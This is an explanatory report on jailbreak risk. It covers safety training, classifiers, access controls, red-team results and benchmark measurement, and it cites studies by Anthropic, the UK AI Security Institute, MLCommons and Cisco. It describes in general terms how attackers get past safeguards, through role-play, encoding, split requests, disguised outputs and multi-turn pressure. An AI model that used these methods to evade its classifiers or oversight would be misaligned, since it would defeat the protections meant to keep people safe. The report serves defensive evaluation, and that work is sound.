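# Where jailbreak risk comes from: attack prompts, system design and deployment

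## What a jailbreak is and where it can enter

A jailbreak is a way of getting an AI system to produce output that its provider has disallowed. Most of these systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are trained on huge collections of text to answer requests in ordinary language. A model that can help a student with chemistry or programming can also help someone make a poison or write a computer virus, so companies limit what their systems will do. Computer Weekly reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found a way around these limits in every system it examined, though some systems were much better protected than others.

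Few people run such models on their own machines. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one company hosts the model, other companies build applications on it, and the public uses the applications. "Provider" can thus mean more than one company. The developer trains the model and usually hosts it. The operator turns the model into a product, and may be the same company as the developer, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT. A deployment is the model together with its product, safeguards, users and operator.

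### Who disallows the output

The developer sets most of the rules through a published usage policy and safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests. The operator can add narrower rules, such as restricting a bank's assistant to banking topics. The law also forbids some output, regardless of either company's rules. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on eleven kinds of harm and singles out child sexual exploitation as the only kind whose content has no lawful purpose.

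Jailbreaks therefore vary widely in how serious they are. Tricking the bank's assistant into writing a love poem breaks an operator's rule but hurts nobody, whereas getting usable instructions for a weapon breaks a developer's rule and perhaps a law.

A rule also does nothing until somebody builds a safeguard to enforce it. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers rewrite a policy rule, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, as a requirement that safeguards prevent such use. It also advises them to state which attackers they have in mind.

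### What counts as a jailbreak

Most definitions limit jailbreaks to prompts, the text or images that a user submits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large international group of experts, describes them as prompts designed to get around safeguards and make a system produce harmful content. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, also includes changes to a model's safety mechanisms or to its weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies weight changes separately because they require control of the model, not just the ability to query it.

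The definition of a jailbreak affects any argument about its causes. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published. Once someone has removed its tendency to refuse, the model answers plainly worded requests it would have refused before. If that counts as a jailbreak, some jailbreaks need no clever prompt.

Some jailbreaks work for only a single request, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of disallowed requests. Universal jailbreaks worry safety teams more because the attacker does not have to find a new one for each request.

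Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking, though people often use the two terms interchangeably, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) has complained about. In indirect prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will later read on a user's behalf. NIST distinguishes the two attacks by who is attacking. In a jailbreak the attacker is usually the main user of the system, whereas in indirect injection the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. The two can overlap, since planted instructions may themselves contain a jailbreak. They also share a cause. Zhou and colleagues point out that current models receive the operator's instructions, the user's words and outside documents as one sequence of text, and that nothing in the model enforces a boundary between them.

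Some misuse does not break the model's rules. A fraudster may ask for a polite business letter in good French and send it to a victim. This request is dual-use, meaning that it serves legitimate and harmful purposes equally well, and a system that grants it is working as its provider intended. Tightening the rules does not always help, because some harmful knowledge may consist of parts that harmless work also needs, as *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) concedes.

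Sometimes a system fails to refuse a harmful request even without a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues put 264 plainly worded hazardous requests to eight open-weight models, and their automated judge rated 11.08% of the answers unsafe. When they applied known jailbreak techniques to the same requests, the figure rose to 18.65%. Both numbers are rough, because the team had chosen requests that already drew unsafe answers from at least two systems in an earlier screening, and the judge made many errors. Still, the larger figure alone would overstate the effect of the attacks, since plain requests also produced many unsafe answers.

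### The path of a request

Suppose someone asks a coding assistant for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. An operator has built the assistant on another company's model. Deployments use different checks in different orders, but general guidance on safeguards describes most of the checks that might apply to such a request.

The account check happens before the person types anything. It is one of the access controls, which decide who may use a model, which features they can use and how much they can use it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, compares these controls to the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities. It also suggests monitoring accounts afterwards for abrupt changes in activity or a change of owner. The check fails if the person uses a stolen login, a borrowed account or a false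 identity. Control is often split between the model's host and an operator who builds an application on it. The host authenticates whoever calls its model, but when an operator's application makes the call, the operator may be the only one able to check the application's users. A reseller adds another company between the host and those users.

Next, the operator's software joins the request to the system prompt, the instructions that the operator wrote for the model in advance. In a coding assistant, these might limit the model to programming and rule out malicious code. The operator might leave out a rule or give the model a role that makes it more compliant. Even a careful system prompt is text in the same sequence as the request, so the user may be able to override it.

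An input classifier may then check the request. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and can block them. The host commonly runs one, and an operator can add its own. A classifier can wrongly pass a disguised request for ransomware, or wrongly block a security lecturer who wants to explain how ransomware works.

If the request gets through, the next obstacle is the model's own safety training, which the developer controls. NIST describes two weaknesses in it. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and attackers look for requests where the training to follow instructions outweighs the training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns many languages, formats and styles in its general training, but safety training covers only some of them, so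 the model may understand a harmful request in an unusual form but not refuse it. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, that is, train it further on their own data, and Zhou and colleagues cite attacks that use this service to remove the safety training.

An output classifier checks the answer before it reaches the user. It can catch attacks that the input check missed, because a heavily disguised request may still produce recognisable malicious code. Attackers respond by getting the model to disguise its answer as well. Whoever runs the classifier, usually the host, decides what happens when it flags an answer. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposes refusing outright when the classifier is confident and telling the user which verification would unlock the answer. In borderline cases, the system could generate the answer but log it in more detail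 and review it further before releasing it. A stricter setting stops more attackers but also turns away more legitimate users.

Layering several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker must get past all of them is called defence in depth. How much it helps depends on whether the layers fail on different requests. If two classifiers each miss one malicious request in ten, and their misses are independent, only one in a hundred gets past both. If the same disguises fool both, one in ten still gets through. NIST warns that AI-based detectors may share failures with the models they monitor.

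The remaining stages work mostly after the model has answered. The host and the operator can each log the requests and answers that pass through their own systems, but neither has a record of what happens on a copy of an open-weight model that someone runs at home. Logging also doesn't stop anyone unless someone examines the logs. Human review, by staff of the host or the operator, can catch patterns that a classifier misses, but it may come days after the user has received the code, and reviewers also disagree. When nine people independently judged the same 40 answers for Maple and colleagues, their agreement on whether an answer was unsafe was high, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it was only 0.63 on how much the answer would help someone do harm.

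Finally, the host or the operator can ban the account. Google DeepMind's paper recommends penalties for jailbreak attempts and for letting unauthorised people use a registered account. A ban works only until the person opens another account, so it depends on the account check. A ban also leaves the weakness open to everyone else. For that reason, the AI Security Institute lists maintenance safeguards, which keep the other protections effective over time, alongside safeguards that restrict access and those that restrict what the system will do.

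### Attack success, hazard and risk

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of test requests for which an attack obtains the disallowed output under a stated test setup:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attacked test requests that obtain the disallowed output}}{\text{all attacked test requests}}$$

An attack that works on 30 of 200 requests has a success rate of 15%. Definitions of success differ between studies, so their rates are hard to compare. A low success rate is also less reassuring if attackers can keep trying. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Rate limits, monitoring and bans affect how many attempts an attacker gets, but a test of the model alone would not measure them.

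Maple and colleagues distinguish three terms that discussions of jailbreaks tend to confuse. A hazard is a potential source or category of harm, such as violent crime or, in the example above, ransomware. An attack is the mechanism somebody uses to draw out the hazardous behaviour, such as role-play or an encoded request. Risk combines the likelihood of a hazardous outcome with its severity. Somebody can use the same attack for many hazards, each of which may also be open to other attacks.

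An attack success rate therefore does not measure risk, because it leaves out how many people will try the attack, whether they can use what they get and how much damage they can do with it. It also leaves out the capability gain, meaning what a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond what other available tools provide. For example, a jailbreak that reliably produces instructions anyone can find in a library adds little danger.

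### Two answers to where the risk comes from

One view, which has considerable evidence behind it, is that jailbreak risk comes from crafted prompts that exploit weak safety training. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), reviewing earlier research, reports 131 online communities devoted to jailbreaks and an automated method that succeeded more than 90% of the time against models such as ChatGPT and Llama-2. Llama-2 dates from 2023, so that figure is weak evidence about current systems. The rise from 11.08% to 18.65% is newer evidence for this view, because Maple and colleagues changed the form of the requests but kept the models the same. On this view, developers should focus on better safety training and red teaming, which means authorised attempts to make a system fail in order to find and fix its weaknesses.

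The rival view is that the risk comes from product design, access controls and the conduct of the organisation that runs the system. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) supports part of it. The study kept the attacks fixed while using the system prompt to give the model different personalities, and the model's resistance changed. Consistent with this view, NIST suggests that, because models remain highly vulnerable, companies can design their systems on the assumption that a model will produce malicious output if malicious people can access it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) lists safety training, monitoring, and the restriction of dangerous models to authenticated groups of users as separate safeguards. If this view is right, a company may reduce the risk more by checking identities, choosing safer defaults and acting on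 its own logs than by doing another round of training.

Researchers have focused more on the model's behaviour. Of the 120 studies of hosted AI services that Zhou and colleagues coded, 44.2% concentrate on whether the model keeps to its intended behaviour. The true share is probably higher, because the team only sampled that literature while trying to collect the smaller ones in full. The same survey found that researchers test defences on live commercial services less than half as often as they test attacks there. Evidence about how well whole deployments resist attacks is therefore thin compared with the plentiful evidence about prompts, though this does not show that prompts matter less than the first answer supposes.

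The two answers overlap, because a crafted prompt sent to a hosted model does harm only if the rest of the deployment lets the model's output through. They differ on whether a better-trained model or better safeguards around the same model would have prevented the harm. An experiment can vary one and hold the other fixed. Incidents and lawsuits seldom allow that, so the evidence has to come from what people typed, which safeguards were running and what the company did once it knew about the problem.

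## Crafted attacks on models guarded by classifiers

The best evidence that crafted prompts matter comes from experiments in which a model refuses a plain request but complies when the same request takes another form. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) reports such experiments on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which were among the most capable models of the time. It also proposes the two weaknesses of safety training that NIST describes: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

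### Why safety training fails

Wei and colleagues used the two weaknesses to explain existing jailbreaks and to design new ones. Some of the attacks based on competing objectives made harmless-looking demands about the form of the answer, which made it hard for the model to refuse.

To check this explanation, the team altered the part of an attack that was supposed to make it succeed. When they reversed instructions that discouraged refusal, the attack no longer produced a disallowed answer to any request in their main test set. The altered prompt was about as long and odd as the original, so oddness alone could not explain why the original worked.

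That test set contained 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming, the kind of example the companies had used to improve their models. The new attacks succeeded on all 32 and on more than 96% of all the requests tested, which included a larger set that the team had not looked at while designing the attacks. Any on-topic answer counted as a success, even if it was inaccurate, so the figures measure how often the models failed to refuse, not how useful their answers were.

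Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem. Training a larger model towards the same conflicting goals would not remove the conflict, and the model may learn to read more kinds of text that safety training does not cover. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a simple filter cannot catch a request written in a code that only the main model can decode.

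This account is still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent one, but says the specific reasons for these failures are not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports some support for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine several techniques, each of which a model can resist on its own.

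Also in 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that attackers could automate part of the work. Their program searched for strings of characters that made a model less likely to refuse, and strings found on some models also worked on others. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on a freely available model and use it against a commercial one.

Attacks still transferred between models two years later. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK's AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break their rules while acting as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and attacks that worked on the most resistant models tended to work on the others too. The overall success rates overstate how well jailbreaks worked,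 because they include indirect prompt injection, which succeeded far more often than direct requests.

### How constitutional classifiers work

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tried to rely less on safety training by putting other AI systems around the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers, one that checks the user's input and one that checks the model's output. They are named after a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that sets out which content is acceptable. The rules for chemical weapons, for instance, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals.

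Anthropic needed many examples of both kinds to train the classifiers. It used a model without safety training to write requests covering the categories in the constitution, with harmful and harmless answers. It then translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. It used another automated process to generate new attacks. To make the classifiers less likely to block too much, it added a large collection of harmless requests and answers.

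The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and can stop the answer partway through. It therefore has to predict from the first few tokens whether the complete answer will be harmful. The training procedure minimises this quantity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}\big(y,\ p(y=1 \mid t_{1:k})\big)$$

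Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $y$ is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. $p(y=1 \mid t_{1:k})$ is the classifier's estimate, after the first $k$ tokens, of the probability that the answer is harmful. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is a penalty that grows as this estimate moves away from $y$. The formula adds up this penalty over every $k$, so a classifier scores better the earlier it recognises a harmful answer. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ rewards the classifier for continuing to predict ordinary text well, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term.

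In use, the system cuts off the answer once the estimate passes a threshold.

### Results with and without the classifiers

Anthropic tested two versions, and their results are easy to confuse. The first was a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To win the full amount, an attacker had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. Anthropic estimated that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the attacks. They submitted 113 reports, none of which met that standard. However, the prototype was impractical for real use because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's public website.

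One report seemed to meet the standard at first, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error in the software around the output classifier. After the classifier had flagged an answer as harmful, the error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user.

Anthropic chose a universal jailbreak as the threshold because it was most concerned about people without expertise who would need help with many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues offer a similar calculation only as an illustration. Real steps are not independent or equally difficult, and an attacker can try again or look up a missing step elsewhere.

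The team also measured what each safeguard contributed, using a sample of prompts from the red-teaming programme. The attack success rate was about 16% against a model with no safety training and about 14% against the normal, safety-trained model. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The first two rates were low, probably because many attackers had reworded the questions until they no longer asked for anything very harmful. On these prompts, the classifiers reduced the success rate much more than safety training did.

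To make the second version practical enough for a real product, Anthropic built it from a smaller model, adjusted the thresholds and added more examples of harmless content. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, the company then tried 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons on Claude with and without the classifiers. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The 86% figure does not describe typical misuse, because the team had discarded prompts that failed even against a model with no safety training.

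In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, too small a change to be statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so it affected students and chemists more. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Human attackers can adapt to a defence, unlike a fixed set of prompts. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public try for a week to make a classifier-guarded Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close.

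The public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fixed weaknesses as they appeared. The result shows that people could beat the classifiers given time, but not how many would have beaten the full deployment.

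### The 2026 successor

Further testing showed that attackers could exploit the design's use of separate classifiers for input and output. Some spread a harmful request through harmless material and had the model put it back together. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to anyone who had not read the request.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. This worked better but used 50% more compute, so they added a first check that needs less. In the final design, this check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes while it writes. If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, the system passes it to a larger classifier and combines the two scores. In a month of tests on live traffic,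 about 5.5% of exchanges went to the larger classifier.

The combination helps because the probe and the external classifier tend to make different mistakes. The team found that the probe's and classifier's scores on jailbreak attempts were less closely correlated than the scores of two external classifiers.

The table compares the designs Cunningham and colleagues tested. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

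| Design | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Running cost (original = 100) | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two external classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
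| Probe followed by external classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design, and none found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions at that level of detail. Anthropic estimates that the design adds roughly 1% to the computation required. The reduction in added computation is large and easy to measure, but the evidence of greater resistance to attacks is weaker. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one could partly be luck. The teams also attacked different versions of Claude, and the questions and rewards changed over time.

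Anthropic also reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the original design, it refused 0.073% of live traffic. That suggests the new architecture accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

Whether a universal jailbreak is found also depends on who looks for it. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks in the third design in the table, although they needed automated tools and considerable effort. Some attacks also made the model less useful. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly under normal conditions, but only 32.3% under one kind of disguise and 49% under another. An attacker may therefore get past the classifiers and still receive a poor answer, though the gap between the two disguises suggests that better ones are possible.

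### Tests by the UK government

Anthropic tested its own product, but the UK AI Security Institute has attacked systems from many companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of this work. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. These attacks reliably obtained disallowed answers that were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

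Some of these attacks were much harder to find than others. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological weapons. An expert broke the first in about 10 minutes with a publicly known attack, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The UK government described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations", but the institute does not identify the systems or their makers. The comparison may therefore reflect differences between companies as well as progress over time.

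Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gave more examples in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Davies called expert time a "pretty rough metric", and it depends on the testers' skill. A novice would probably need much longer, while someone who copied a published attack might need almost no time.

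In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that its red team had got hacking advice from the newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours. The institute passes such findings to AI companies so they can fix the weaknesses.

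### Capability, effort and the cost of an attack

The institute found little sign that more capable models are harder to fool, even though they should understand better what a user is trying to do. Using data from the Gray Swan competition, it compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack and obtained an $R^2$ of 0.097, which means that a straight-line relationship with capability accounts for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. More capable models did tend to do slightly better, but Davies pointed out that the effect was tiny compared with the 40-fold difference in expert time.

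A single science test is an imperfect measure of capability, and the competition involved agents, with many of the attacks hidden in outside material. The comparison therefore does not directly show how capability affects resistance to universal jailbreaks for biological weapons, but it is consistent with the prediction by Wei and colleagues that making models larger would not be enough.

The UK AI Security Institute attributes most of the variation to how much effort companies put into building, testing and deploying safeguards. That would explain why the same model could resist one kind of request for hours and another for only minutes. Companies often build extra monitoring for biological weapons alone, partly because blocking those requests interferes with fewer legitimate uses.

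More recent tests also found large differences between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports automated attacks on four leading models under the same conditions. The researchers estimated how much an attacker would need to spend to find one attack that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a given field. Finding one cost less than $300 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found no such attack on GPT-5.6 Sol or on Claude Fable 5, which has its own classifiers, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These estimates assume that the attacker does little beyond running the software, so an expert might spend less.

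FAR.AI credits the stronger results to more than a year of investment in layered defences, but its test cannot prove that because the four models differ in many other ways. Anthropic's experiments give better evidence of the effect of defences, because they changed only the classifiers and kept the model and prompts the same. Together with the institute's results, they suggest that a prompt's chance of success depends heavily on what the developer has built around the model.

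The model's own training still matters. The institute names OpenAI's newer methods of safety training among the reasons for progress, alongside Anthropic's classifiers. The boundary between the model and its safeguards has also become less clear, since Anthropic's probe uses the model's internal calculations. Classifiers don't remove the original problem, because they are trained AI systems too, and attackers have repeatedly found prompts that fool them.

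Even the better-protected models sometimes fail under repeated testing. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would obtain help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 51% for Astra and 95% for Neon, though one success is much less than a universal jailbreak.

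The institute expects safeguards to delay misuse rather than prevent it altogether. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so an ability that only a few well-protected systems have today will later appear in less protected ones. Strong safeguards on the leading systems can provide what the institute calls an "adaptation buffer", time for governments and others to prepare before dangerous uses become cheap and widely available.

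## How jailbreaks are tested: benchmarks and product red teams

Most published figures about jailbreaks come from benchmarks, where researchers give several models the same prompts and count the disallowed answers. Companies also use red teams to attack particular products. The method affects what testers can find. Testers who send prompts straight to a model may find gaps in its safety training, but not a weak account check or outdated software elsewhere in the product.

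### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons is a consortium of companies and universities that develops standard tests for AI systems. Maple and colleagues designed its jailbreak benchmark for one situation, in which an attacker sends a single text message and receives an answer. They left conversations, images and agents for later versions.

The team began with about 12,000 plainly worded requests from an existing MLCommons safety test and ran them on 12 models. They wanted clearly hazardous requests that most models handled safely, because an attack can only weaken a refusal if the model refuses in the first place. For each kind of harm, they dropped any request that drew unsafe answers from fewer than two models, ranked the rest by how many models had answered safely, and kept the top 75. Two reviewers then picked 24 from each set of 75 that were short, clear and easy to transform, which gave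 the benchmark 264 "seed" prompts in total.

The researchers rewrote the seeds using twelve known jailbreak techniques. They first tried different versions of each technique on three models and kept the versions that worked best. They later dropped one technique from the results because of a problem with the automated judge. MLCommons keeps the rewritten prompts secret so that attackers cannot reuse them and developers cannot train their models to pass the test. Authorised reviewers can inspect the prompts, but other researchers cannot repeat the test exactly.

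Maple and colleagues chose the eight open-weight models mainly by number of downloads. They left out closed models partly because the companies' terms of service may forbid this kind of testing. The results are therefore weak evidence about products such as ChatGPT, which have further safeguards around the model.

The judge gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2. "Legitimization" measures whether the answer treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and "enablement" measures how much it helps someone carry it out. For most kinds of harm, an answer counts as unsafe if either score is 2. An answer is therefore unsafe if it condemns a crime but explains how to commit it, or if it endorses the crime without giving useful instructions. Anthropic set a much higher threshold in its classifier tests, which counted only detailed answers.

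To measure how much an attack weakens a model, Maple and colleagues use the "resilience gap":

$$\text{resilience gap} = \text{share of safe answers to plain requests} - \text{share of safe answers under attack}$$

The gap averaged 7.57 percentage points across all the models. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests.

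Those three models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, or they may not have understood the disguised requests. The judge may also have failed to understand disguised answers. Maple and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, so a negative gap is not proof of good safety training. They also recommend reading the scores alongside measures of capability, since a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe.

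In an earlier version of the benchmark, MLCommons found that all 39 models scored worse under attack than on the ordinary safety test. The gap for text models averaged 19.8 points. MLCommons changed the models, requests, attacks and judge between versions, so the fall to 7.57 points is not evidence that models have improved.

The attacks made the most difference where models were best at refusing plain requests. The share of unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for weapons of mass harm. For sexual content, where models already gave many unsafe answers, it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. However, the rates for plain requests are based on only 192 answers for each kind of harm (24 requests to each of eight models), so the 1.56% for violent crime represents three answers.

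Role-play or template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that asked for a particular answer structure did so 32.8% of the time. Encoded text, direct commands to ignore the rules and small wording changes each produced unsafe answers between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. This suggests that the models were more vulnerable to a change in the apparent purpose of a request than to a change in how it was written. Some of the low rates for encoded text may just mean that a model could not decode the request.

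### Cisco's tests with single messages and conversations

An attacker can continue the conversation after a model refuses a request. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested how much this matters for 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security products. They sent each model 2,006 single messages and also attacked it through conversations in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies.

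Success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single messages and from 7.9% to 88.3% for conversations. The two tests also ranked the models differently, as these results show:

| Model | Single message | Conversation | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
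| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

Single-message attacks succeeded almost as often against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite as against the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast. In conversations, attacks succeeded least often against Nova 2 Lite and most often against Grok, out of all 15 models, so a buyer who looked only at single-message scores would have missed the difference.

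Turning on Grok's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, cut the success rate of attacks in conversations from 88.30% to 43.47%. The attacks were the same, so the drop came from a product setting that the operator chooses. This is only one comparison, and other models may respond differently.

Some of the change in the last column probably comes from differences in what the attackers asked for and how they asked, rather than from letting them continue. Attacks on every Amazon Nova model succeeded less often in conversations than in single messages. The success rate could hardly have fallen if the conversations had simply given the attacker extra turns after the same opening message. Conley and Chang also used far fewer conversational attacks (about 466 per model) than single-message attacks, and sorted the two kinds into different categories.

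The absolute rates need similar caution. Cisco's team deliberately included prompts known to work well, so the figures do not estimate how often ordinary misuse succeeds. Conley and Chang calculated their margins of error as if every attack were independent, but each conversation contained almost five attacks on average, so the true margins are probably wider.

The study tested models without an operator's system prompt or content filters. In a blog post about the results, Cisco concludes that if no model withstands persistent attackers, security has to move outside the model, and it mentions its own product, AI Defense. That conclusion may be right, and Anthropic's experiments with classifiers support it, but Cisco has a commercial interest in it. The study did not test outside safeguards, so it gives no evidence of how much they would help.

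Cisco's researchers have since tested well-known chatbots too. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that the researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two jailbreak success rates are comparable only if they are meant to measure the same thing and the tests measure it accurately. They say jailbreak researchers often make a mistake like calling a new medical treatment better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

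Poorly chosen requests can make a benchmark's results misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier study that used 160 supposedly harmful requests based on companies' usage policies. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% succeeded without any jailbreak. Many were not harmful, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, the team judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two acceptable. The earlier study had reported a success rate of more than 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented it as a failure to enforce the policy.

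The judge matters as well. If a judge makes errors, the measured success rate will on average be

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the true share of harmful answers. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of harmful answers the judge flags, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless answers it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both produce harmful answers half the time. The judge is right about 80% of each model's answers, but it misses more of the harmful answers from the first model and flags more of the harmless answers from the second. It would give the first a success rate of 46% and the second 60%, although they are equally safe.

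Under this formula, the MLCommons results are inconsistent with the error rates measured for the benchmark's judge. Maple and colleagues checked the judge against 859 human-labelled answers. It missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. With those error rates, the measured rate of unsafe answers would average at least 37.9%, even if every answer were safe, but the benchmark's rate under attack was only 18.65%. The judge must therefore have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe answers in the benchmark than in the labelled set, perhaps because the benchmark contained more obvious refusals. Error rates measured on one set of answers may not apply to another, which makes it difficult to correct the results.

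MLCommons tries to reduce the effect of the judge's errors by grading each model relative to a reference model, assuming that many of those errors affect both equally. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may differ between models and attacks.

Many judges are language models that can give different verdicts on the same answer. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, ran four automated attacks on five models. They compared the usual method, in which one harmful verdict counts as a success, with a stricter one that required ten in a row. The stricter method lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, and for one attack the rate fell from 96% to 80%.

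When they removed the randomness from the judge, the drop disappeared, so the judge had caused it. A judge without randomness is more consistent, but it may make the same mistake every time. The attacks ranked in the same order of success under the stricter method, which suggests that rankings within a single study are more reliable than the percentages. Some of these tests used only ten requests, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

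Another difference is how many tries each attack gets. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an established one. The original researchers generated 392 answers to each request with the new method and picked the one that looked most harmful, but generated only one answer with the established method. Much of the new method's apparent advantage may have come from the extra tries.

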